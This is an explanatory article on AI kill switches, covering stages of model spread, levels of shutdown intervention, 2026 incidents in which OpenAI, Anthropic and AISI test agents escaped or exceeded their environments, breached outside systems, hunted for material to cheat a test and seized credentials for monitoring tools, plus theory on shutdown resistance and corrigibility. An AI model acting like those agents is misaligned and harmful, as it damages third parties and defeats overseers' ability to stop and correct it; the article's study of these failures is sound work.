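# Kill switches, master keys and source code: whether people can regain control of an AI system that has spread

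## Stopping an AI system, and what changes when copies spread

An AI kill switch is any prepared means of quickly stopping or restricting an artificial intelligence (AI) system, at any level from its software to its power supply. Stopping a system is difficult when it is running on machines its developer does not own, acting in ways its controllers did not intend, and they cannot direct it. Such a system is called a runaway system or, by many writers, a "rogue AI". The developer might try to send it a shutdown command. The developer might also have built in a master key, a secret input known only to its holder that makes the system stop or obey. The developer still has the code it wrote and its own copy of the model, and may hope that these give it some control over the copies elsewhere.

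Emergency shutdown systems are common in other fields. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji's *AI Kill Switches* (2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares an AI kill switch to the safety systems that halt a refinery or a chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. Politicians in the United States have proposed requiring something similar for AI, and companies are working on it too. OpenAI has been doing so since a July 2026 incident in which, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. AI does not yet have an equivalent of an industrial emergency switch. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall in *What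 even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that it is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

### The parts of a system and who holds them

The core of a deployed AI system is its model, which is made up of numbers called weights that are learned in training. A computer combines the weights with a user's input to work out a response. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The source code is separate and consists of the programs people wrote to train the model, run it and connect it to other things. Owning this code doesn't give a developer control over copies of the weights elsewhere, because other people can write their own programs to run them.

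A model by itself only turns input into output. To act, it needs software, often called a harness, that passes its output to tools such as a web browser or a command line and feeds the results back in. The harness usually also has passwords or access keys that let the model use accounts and services. A copy is one running instance of a model together with its harness. A single weights file can produce thousands of copies. An unused weights file on a disk is not yet a copy, but anyone with the hardware can turn it into one.

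All of this runs on chips, mostly in data centres, and the chips need electricity, cooling and a network connection. One organisation rarely controls all of these parts. A hosted model, for example, runs only on machines its developer owns or rents, and users reach it over a network. The developer holds the weights and the source code, but a cloud company may own the chips, a utility supplies the power, telecommunications firms carry the traffic, and customers may have written the harnesses that connect the model to their own systems.

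Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a given means of shutdown, and point out that this need not be the technology's developer. They also stress that each part allows both narrow and broad action. A network operator can block one address temporarily or cut the connections among many. A data centre operator can disconnect a single chip or the whole building. Broad action is more likely to catch a system whose location is uncertain, but it also does more damage to others who depend on the same equipment.

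### Four stages of spread

How many of these parts the developer can reach depends on where the copies are running. Four situations cover the range.

| Stage of spread | Where the copies run | Who can switch them off |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hosted by the developer | Machines the developer owns or rents, in one data centre or many | The developer, sometimes through its cloud provider |
| 2. On a few known outside machines | Identified machines that belong to someone else | The owners of those machines, or the firms that supply them with power and connections |
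| 3. Held by many independent people | The computers of anyone who has obtained the weights | Each holder separately |
| 4. On unknown machines | Places that nobody has yet identified, with new copies replacing lost ones | Nobody, until someone finds the copies |

A large system can still be in stage 1. A developer that controls all of a system's computers can stop them together by software, even though, as Axios observes, a strong AI system runs across many computers and has no single plug to pull. A host can also withdraw a model from the whole world at once, as a case from June 2026 shows. The US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, and the result, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts, was in effect a global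 shutdown of both models. The order rested on export control law, and the case did not test what happens when a system resists.

At stage 2 the technical task may be just as easy, but the developer can no longer do it alone. Someone else owns the machine, and that owner has to agree or a court or government has to compel them. Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that existing tools from cryptography and cybersecurity could isolate or contain a system as long as the defenders know where it is running. He called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, and he thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

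Stage 3 often begins when the developer of an open-weight model deliberately publishes its weights for anyone to download. Each person who has the weights can then decide whether to run the model and when to stop. They can also change how it behaves through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Many of these people may be easy to find, and most may be using the model lawfully and harmlessly. But stopping every copy is hard because there are many holders acting independently, and a request to delete the model only works on those willing to comply.

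Stage 4 adds two difficulties. The defenders do not know where the copies are, and the system, or people helping it, can start new copies when old ones disappear. The total then falls only while people remove copies faster than new ones start. Whether a system could keep replacing copies depends on how much hardware it needs and how easily it can get that hardware.

A model does not have to pass through the stages in order. Publishing the weights takes it straight from stage 1 to stage 3. A model can also be at two stages at once, if a thief copies the weights to machines that nobody can locate while the developer continues to host the model. A copy on an unknown machine moves back to an earlier stage when investigators find that machine. The number of copies is a poor measure of how much control remains, since ten thousand copies in the developer's own data centres are easier to stop than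 three on machines that nobody can identify.

Feldgoise and colleagues also contrast two kinds of incident. If a malicious customer is misusing a commercially deployed model, the companies involved can block the customer's network address, restrict access to the model, block the harness or disconnect the chips. If an agent has escaped a contained environment without the deployer's knowledge, stopping it may take a combination of broader measures and more coordination among those who control them. They write that before anyone can give a sensible order, someone has to establish where the incident originates, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who controls that measure and how to contact them.

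### Stopping, containing and eradicating

Shutting down an AI system can mean three things. Stopping one copy requires only control of the machine it runs on. Containment stops the system from spreading to new machines or coordinating its copies, even if some of them keep running. Eradication removes every copy. At stage 1, a developer can achieve all three with much the same action, which may be why people seldom distinguish between them when they talk about "turning it off".

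Once copies are running elsewhere, containing the system is very different from eradicating it. Partial containment can still be useful, because a system cut off from most of its machines and accounts can do less harm and gives people more time to respond. Partial eradication may not last. Suppose defenders delete 9,900 of 10,000 copies. If every remaining copy can start another, and so can each new one, the total will be back above 10,000 after seven doublings.

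Eradication is also much harder to confirm. An engineer can check that one copy has stopped by looking at one machine, but to confirm eradication, investigators would have to show that no copy remains anywhere, including on machines they have never heard of. That includes stored weights, which draw no power and send no traffic while nobody is running them. At stage 3, complete removal would also mean deleting files from the computers of a great many people who had done nothing wrong.

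Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, described a kill switch to Hall as "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, apparently with this variety of aims in mind. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, considers the image of a switch too simple for so many interconnected technologies and would drop it altogether.

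### Turing and Wiener

The idea of controlling an intelligent machine through its power supply is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, raised it in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. No recording survives, but the BBC's transcript and Turing's own script do, according to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004).

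The remark comes near the end, where Turing considers why people dislike the thought of a thinking machine. Such a machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", Turing said, the human species would feel greatly humbled. He made this concession in passing, while discussing human pride, and did not argue that cutting the power would work or fail. He thought the danger was remote, but that it would probably arrive within a thousand years if it came at all.

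Earlier in the talk, Turing explained that a digital computer is a universal machine, which means that with a suitable program and enough storage and speed, it can do the work of any other calculating machine. It follows, though Turing did not say so, that a program is not tied to the computer on which it first ran, and cutting the power to that computer stops the program only there. He guessed that imitating a human brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer, one of the few then in operation. His account therefore supports the worry that software can move, but also the hope that it can move only to machines big enough to run it.

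Nine years later, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine's operation because they built it (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, *Science*, 1960). His evidence included checkers (draughts) programs that learned from their past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener concluded that the programmers no longer had fully effective control of them.

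Part of Wiener's argument is that machines work faster than people, so human criticism of what a machine is doing may come long after it could have helped. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly may hit the wall before the brakes take effect. The other part is that people act by feedback, adjusting what they do by observing its results. People who have the means to change a machine's course therefore also need to know that they should use them. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the patient's muscles are sound but the patient can no longer sense their position and so cannot stand. When a machine handles incoming data faster than its operators can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

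One of Wiener's examples has little to do with speed. The owner of a bottle factory programmes it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a mass of unsaleable bottles. Only then does the owner learn that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have halted the line on any day of those six months. Wiener advised that when people cannot intervene in time, they should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

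Neither Turing nor Wiener discussed a machine that acts to protect its own power supply. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which quotes Turing's remark, examines how hard it would be to switch off a machine that could disable the switch. It suggests that switching off an advanced system may be no easier than beating AlphaGo, a champion-level program, at the board game Go. It also cites the opposing view, that an AI system has no reason to resist unless someone programs it to preserve itself.

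### The main answers

Writers who ask whether people could regain control of a runaway system have given several answers, and some hold more than one. The most confident answer is that someone can always intervene, because every copy needs chips, electricity and connections in places that people can reach. Vermeer made a version of this point to Hall, saying that a system needs the physical world for many things, but he also called intervention on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

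Another answer is that people will have control only if they build it in beforehand. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes that governments establish the capability for a coordinated halt in advance. Malo Bourgon told Canadian legislators that an off-switch is a technical, institutional and legal capability that does not yet exist (openparliament.ca). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require certain companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems.

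More pessimistic writers hold that one surviving copy is enough for people to lose control, because it can start others. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also warns that switching off a superintelligent system once would not guarantee that it stays confined permanently, and that people may discover their mistake too late to use any switch.

Others regard the switch itself as a danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that if power grids, communications and finance come to depend on an AI system, shutting it down could do enormous harm. The Washington Examiner article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), written by lawyers and technologists, argues that a compulsory switch would leave the feared problem unsolved and expose critical infrastructure to new risks. It favors regulation focused on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

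## Shutting down a model that its developer still hosts

A developer that hosts its own model can reach every copy but must still decide where to intervene. The options, which Feldgoise and colleagues call intervention levels, range from closing one customer's account to cutting power to a building.

### Levels of intervention

The levels differ in who can act, what stops and who else loses service. For a hosted model, they work roughly as follows, with times measured from the decision to act.

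| Level | Who can act | What stops | Time needed | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The developer, or a firm that resells the model | One customer's use of the model | Seconds to minutes | That customer's legitimate work |
| Harness | Whoever runs it, often a customer | The model's use of tools, or a single task | Seconds if automatic | Other tasks that share the harness |
| Model service | The developer, sometimes its cloud provider | Every copy of the model | Minutes to hours | All products that depend on the model |
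| Network addresses | The operator of the network | Traffic to and from those addresses | Minutes | Other services at the same addresses |
| Single chips | The data centre operator | Copies running on those chips | Minutes | Other jobs on the same chips |
| Whole data centre | The operator or the electricity supplier | Everything in the building | Minutes for a power cut, longer for an orderly shutdown | The work of every other customer there |

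Closing an account does the least damage, but it only helps if the trouble comes from one customer, who may open another account. Blocking the harness takes away the model's means of acting. If a customer wrote and runs the harness, the developer cannot switch it off and has to refuse its requests instead. Software can block a model's actions without waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that watches models during tests. When a model appears to be trying to leave its test environment, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

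Withdrawing the model service stops every copy, including any that nobody suspects. A developer can also slow the service down, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require that ability too.

A network block leaves the copies running. They can no longer reach the blocked addresses, but they can still act on any machine on their own side of the block. Investigators may prefer a block to a power cut because a power cut erases the computers' memory.

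Disconnecting a chip stops whatever is running on it. A large model usually runs across several chips, so losing one can halt a copy of the model, but data centre software often restarts an interrupted job on spare hardware. The operator then has to cancel the job as well. Cutting power to the whole building prevents restarts there, but does not stop copies in the developer's other data centres.

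These options fit Vermeer's remark to Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial. Kahana and Baker both reject the image of a single switch, but they may still agree with Vermeer about local cutoffs. Kahana is concerned with whether companies have decided in advance how they will respond. Without the right policies, he said, they "have no prayer in a kill switch system." He and Baker both said better monitoring was a key to catching incidents early. Nitzberg pointed out that people would have to decide when to act, possibly before they had all the information.

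### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models left the test environment, reached the Internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. This was a stage 1 case because OpenAI was running the models on infrastructure it controlled, even though they were acting on other companies' systems.

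Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

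OpenAI dates the agents' first successful connection to the outside to 00:06 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 8 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It also reports that the last action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July.

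Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its security software uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine ones, and a combination of serious signals revealed it. The company closed the entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, then published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

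At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July.

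By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for more than a week. It had begun to fade before Hugging Face cut access. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs, including those of all the central coordinators they identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and that activity against Hugging Face then dropped significantly. The agents had also found little of use. OpenAI's shutdown on 19 July came six days after the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction, so it did not help end that attack, but it did interrupt agents that were by then taking over parts of OpenAI's own systems.

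The whole recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. Some press accounts put the time before anyone noticed at about four days. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), for example, described the agents as "roaming the internet for over four days before the incident", although the break-in happened during those days. Hugging Face later corrected its own wording on this point and gave the four-and-a-half-day figure, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

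The figure of four days is therefore too long for Hugging Face and much too short for OpenAI. OpenAI took eleven and a half days from the first outside connection to the alert of 19 July, and another day to link the activity to Hugging Face. Paganini (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, came closer with "over a week". Paganini added that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened.

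On 28 July, after the first disclosures, OpenAI (2026) was still finding cases in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials. It had counted four accounts on four services in connection with the Hugging Face attack, and a few more from other tests. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the agents did not reach customer-facing models or datasets, but noze noted that this was the victim's own account, with no outside forensic confirmation. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident, so public knowledge of OpenAI's detection and shutdown comes mainly from OpenAI. The company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

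### From the first alert to a confirmed shutdown

To shut down a model, someone first has to notice the incident. Then come the questions that Feldgoise and colleagues ask: where the incident originated, which measure is right, and who is responsible for it. Finally, someone has to carry out the measure and check that it worked. Feldgoise and colleagues also want to settle beforehand how to check. OpenAI and Hugging Face ran into trouble at almost every step.

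OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before July but did not treat them as an emergency. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent in a training run exchanging messages with other agents, along with cases of forbidden Internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network, and responders traced the activity to the same kind of cybersecurity test that later led to the break-in. At Hugging Face, several security systems also produced signals during the attack, but did not raise their priority enough for anyone to piece them together in time. The company has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

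Hugging Face could see what the attackers were doing but not whose model they were running. When it first disclosed the attack, it could not tell whether the agents used a hosted model that someone had tricked or an open-weight model without restrictions, which would have called for very different responses. Its staff first submitted the attack records to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but at first it did not know about the break-in, and then for several days it did not know that its own agents were behind it.

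**Choosing a measure.** After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. When the agents' activity knocked out an internal server late on 4 July, staff took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. These measures were less disruptive than ending the tests, but they were not enough. People who underestimate an incident will tend to choose too narrow a measure, and the disruption a broader one would cause gives them a reason to. Vermeer told Hall that there are incentives against using a kill switch even where it is trivial to build, since a shutdown disrupts operations and harms a company's competitive position. OpenAI has published nothing showing that such concerns influenced the decision in June, but it concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

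At stage 1, the people who control the switch usually work for the developer, but the warning still has to reach them. The people who responded on 27 June had discovered that agents were using an internal server as a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or how much the communication mattered in early July. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves.

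The first runs were stopped five hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July. In the meantime, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's research infrastructure and obtained credentials for its security systems, including some for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Over the next hours, responders ended six workloads that the models had created, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They also blocked the test from running anywhere and initially blocked all outbound network access from that research environment. Much of this work was cleaning up after the agents, which cutting the power would not have done.

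**Verifying.** Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem after the server failure. It had some reason to, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. The cybersecurity tests restarted on 7 July, and minutes into 8 July agents reached the Internet by another route. The 6 July check had shown only that the old route was closed.

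Stopping the agents also did not remove the access material left over from their attack. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, found this material and used it to regain administrator rights.

Confirming that the models themselves were off took still longer. By 23 July staff had locked the weights of the prototype's model family and reported that all work with it had been shut down. OpenAI says that on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated the prototype, but on 29 July staff shut down another saved version from the same family, which they had overlooked and which was still handling a little traffic. OpenAI took ten days from the alert to find that version, even though it was searching its own systems with full access and needed no one's permission.

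OpenAI is building tools to halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task, which suggests that its responders had no such control in July. It also now expects staff to pause an activity that sets off a serious alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the Internet. It found six, the earliest from April, in which the models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Anthropic's Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations (2026)*). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without Internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided the test environment had left the connection open.

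Nobody at Anthropic or the outside firm noticed at the time, so nobody intervened. One model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. Another published a malicious software package in a public library. The package ran on 15 real systems and stayed up for about an hour before the library's automatic security checks removed it. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had generally checked only a sample of test records afterwards.

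It then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by 31 August. The pauses affected research on unreleased models, which a developer can stop without cutting off customers.

A third case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Most of these agents used Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents Internet access, so they did not have to escape. After general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine, AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines without needing either of the models' developers to act. It then worked with the code-sharing platform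 GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, because agents in later runs had found and reused some of it.

The times involved are very different, but in each case noticing took much longer than stopping.

| Organisation | Activity began | Discovery that led to a stop | Response after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July (first outside connection) | 19 July, after eleven and a half days | Began stopping runs after about five and a half hours |
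| Anthropic | April (earliest incident) | 23 July, after about three months | Stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July, after about three days | Ended all runs within an hour |

The comparison supports Vermeer on the technical point and Kahana and Baker on what matters in practice. A faster switch would have saved OpenAI some hours on 19 July, while recognising the problem on 8 July would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate already knowing the details of the incident, and someone would still have had to act on the alert.

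## Whether an AI system would accept being switched off

OpenAI's staff could stop their agents in July 2026 without the agents' cooperation because they controlled the machines running the agents. A stop message, by contrast, reaches the model as text, and the model has to act on it. Since at least 2008, theorists have studied whether an advanced system would do so, and experimenters have more recently begun to measure it.

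Theorists describe machines as wanting, believing and preferring things. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses these words as shorthand for behaviour, so saying that a chess program wants to checkmate its opponent means that it acts as if it does. They have the same meaning here.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. As he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so the robot has a reason to keep people away from its switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes continued work, which is why Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation would be a subgoal of most other goals.

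A reason to avoid shutdown does no harm in a system that cannot act on it. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people can shut it down and could not stop them from doing so, so the outcome depends only on them. Once a system knows about its switch and can interfere with it, the outcome also depends on the system's goals. A stop command that the model itself carries out is therefore the weakest kind of switch. One that the harness enforces is stronger, provided the model cannot alter the harness. A circuit breaker in a locked room is stronger still, although a system might mislead the person who decides whether to use it.

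Some philosophers doubt that the incentive would have much effect on what a system does in practice. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have many goals, and that survival can serve one while conflicting with another, such as respect for people's wishes. Thorstad is mainly concerned with shutdowns meant to prevent a catastrophe. A catastrophe would defeat many of the goals a system might have, so the argument that the system would resist shutdown needs an extra premise about why it would risk a catastrophe.

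Mathematical versions of the argument have similar gaps. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any of the goals that would have produced the right behaviour in training. In some new situations, most of those goals favour staying on. Thorstad objects that, under this assumption, training would tell us nothing about behaviour in new situations, yet current models do generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related criticism of an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how that agent will behave.

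### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors looked for conditions under which a machine would have a positive reason to leave its switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a machine works for one person and wants whatever is best for that person, but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. It has three options:

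- It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth the average of U over the machine's beliefs, written E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing its plan and letting the person either permit it or press the switch.

Suppose the person knows U and permits the action only if U is greater than 0. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is worth E[max(U, 0)]. In every case max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as the value of either alternative:

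E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine thinks that U could be positive and could be negative.

For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine defers, the person blocks the action when U is −10, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The person's judgement adds 4, so the machine has a reason to keep the switch working.

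But people sometimes choose wrongly. If the person errs with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. That is 5 at an error rate of 0.1 and 2 at a rate of 0.4, the same as acting at once. At higher error rates, the machine does better by disabling the switch.

The break-even point of 0.4 equals the machine's own estimate of the chance that its action is bad. The two match because, with equal stakes on both sides and a machine that leans towards acting, deferring is better only if the person errs less often than the machine expects to be wrong. A machine that is 95% sure of its plan would tolerate an error rate of only 5%, and one that is completely sure would tolerate none. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the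 child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that when the human is imperfectly rational, a machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Designers cannot simply make the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which plans to propose. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, this problem got worse as the machine had more actions to choose from. Their game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. If the machine could learn about U in another way, it might disable the switch first, learn what it needed, and then decide.

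Ryan Carey objected in 2018 that the result depends on programmers giving the machine the right initial beliefs. Suppose the action is worth −10, but a programming error has left the machine certain that it is worth +10. The machine will then treat any attempt to switch it off as a human mistake. Further protests will not help, because a machine that updates its beliefs by the usual rules of probability can never raise a probability that starts at zero. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on something much smaller and easier to check than everything the machine believes about human values.

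*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave an earlier example of this. Programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The machine investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It is uncertain about the details, as the off-switch game suggests it should be, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

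### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off and does not deceive its programmers. It also repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the failure, and preserves people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

"Corrigibility" studies a small part of this problem: how to give a machine a goal that makes it obey a shutdown button without trying to influence whether anyone presses it. The obvious method is to reward the machine for its ordinary work while the button is unpressed and for shutting down once someone presses it, but it is difficult to choose the size of the shutdown reward. Suppose that ordinary work is worth 100, shutdown is worth 50, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button.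 The machine's expected reward is 75. If it gives up 10 units of work to cut the chance of a press to 10%, its expected reward rises to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86, so it interferes. With a shutdown reward of 150, it would instead try to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers.

A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but the right figure changes whenever the machine's prospects do. A technique called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong developed, therefore recalculates it continually. After a press, the machine receives its shutdown reward plus a correction:

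correction = (expected value of work if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown reward if someone presses)

The machine's expected total is then the same whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the machine shuts down when the button is pressed, and that it will not give up any of its ordinary work to make a press more or less likely.

The same proof shows that the machine will not sacrifice anything to make its successors obey the button either. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If leaving out the shutdown function saves the slightest effort, the machine leaves it out. The correction compensates it for whatever it would lose at shutdown, so it has no incentive to make the machinery stop. This is a serious failure in a system that spreads by building modified versions of itself.

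Another failure is that the machine acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 units for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, it expects 10, because it counts only the cases where the button stays unpressed, and those are now all heads. It therefore arranges to be shut down after bad news and, by the same logic, removes anything that would shut it down after good news.

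Soares and colleagues also rejected the simpler remedy of adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button, because a penalty gives the machine a reason to search for forms of manipulation that the definition does not cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They concluded in 2015 that no known design met all their requirements, and that it was hard even to define a safe shutdown for a machine that was, for example, partway through constructing a building.

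### Thornley's shutdown problem and a proposed answer

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why this is difficult. An agent that prefers the button to be pressed, or to stay unpressed, will try to make that happen. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. More patient agents will also give up more now to control the button later, which is a problem because useful agents need patience.

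Thorstad replies that the theorems describe what an agent wants before anyone asks it to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. A shutdown request also gives the agent information, since people who urgently make one have probably seen a danger that the agent has missed. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, and Carey's objection applies here too. The reasoning works only if the agent has learned to treat human requests as evidence or cares about respecting them.

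Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents to have preferences only between possible futures of the same length, where length means the time until shutdown. Such an agent can prefer one ten-day future to another, but has no preference between any ten-day future and any eleven-day one. With some further assumptions about competent behaviour, it follows that the agent will not give anything up to change how long it is likely to run. The proposal does not require the agent to care about people's wishes.

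Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can either allow a shutdown or resist, using effort that could have made one more paperclip.

| Choice | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

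An ordinary maximiser chooses by the last column, so it resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices within each length. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 if it stops early, and 3 rather than 2 if it stops late, so it allows shutdown. The proposal is attractive because the agent does this even though its goal is bad.

The argument requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off, however long it ends up running. Thornley admits exceptions. An agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button simply because that is the most convenient site, so Thornley recommends having several buttons. In another case, an agent treats having resisted and survived as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects to make many more paperclips in that future. The proof does not rule out resistance in that case, although Thornley expects such an agent to put very little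 effort into it.

Thornley's proposal handles copies better than utility indifference does. An exact copy has the same weights and so the same lack of preference about when it stops. To make a successor that resists shutdown, the agent would have to change those weights without damaging its abilities, probably by running its own training process. Thornley considers this hard to do, and easier for people to watch for than every possible form of resistance. But this protection covers only the agent's own actions. A person who holds the weights of an open model can fine-tune them, and the theory does not show that this lack of preference would survive.

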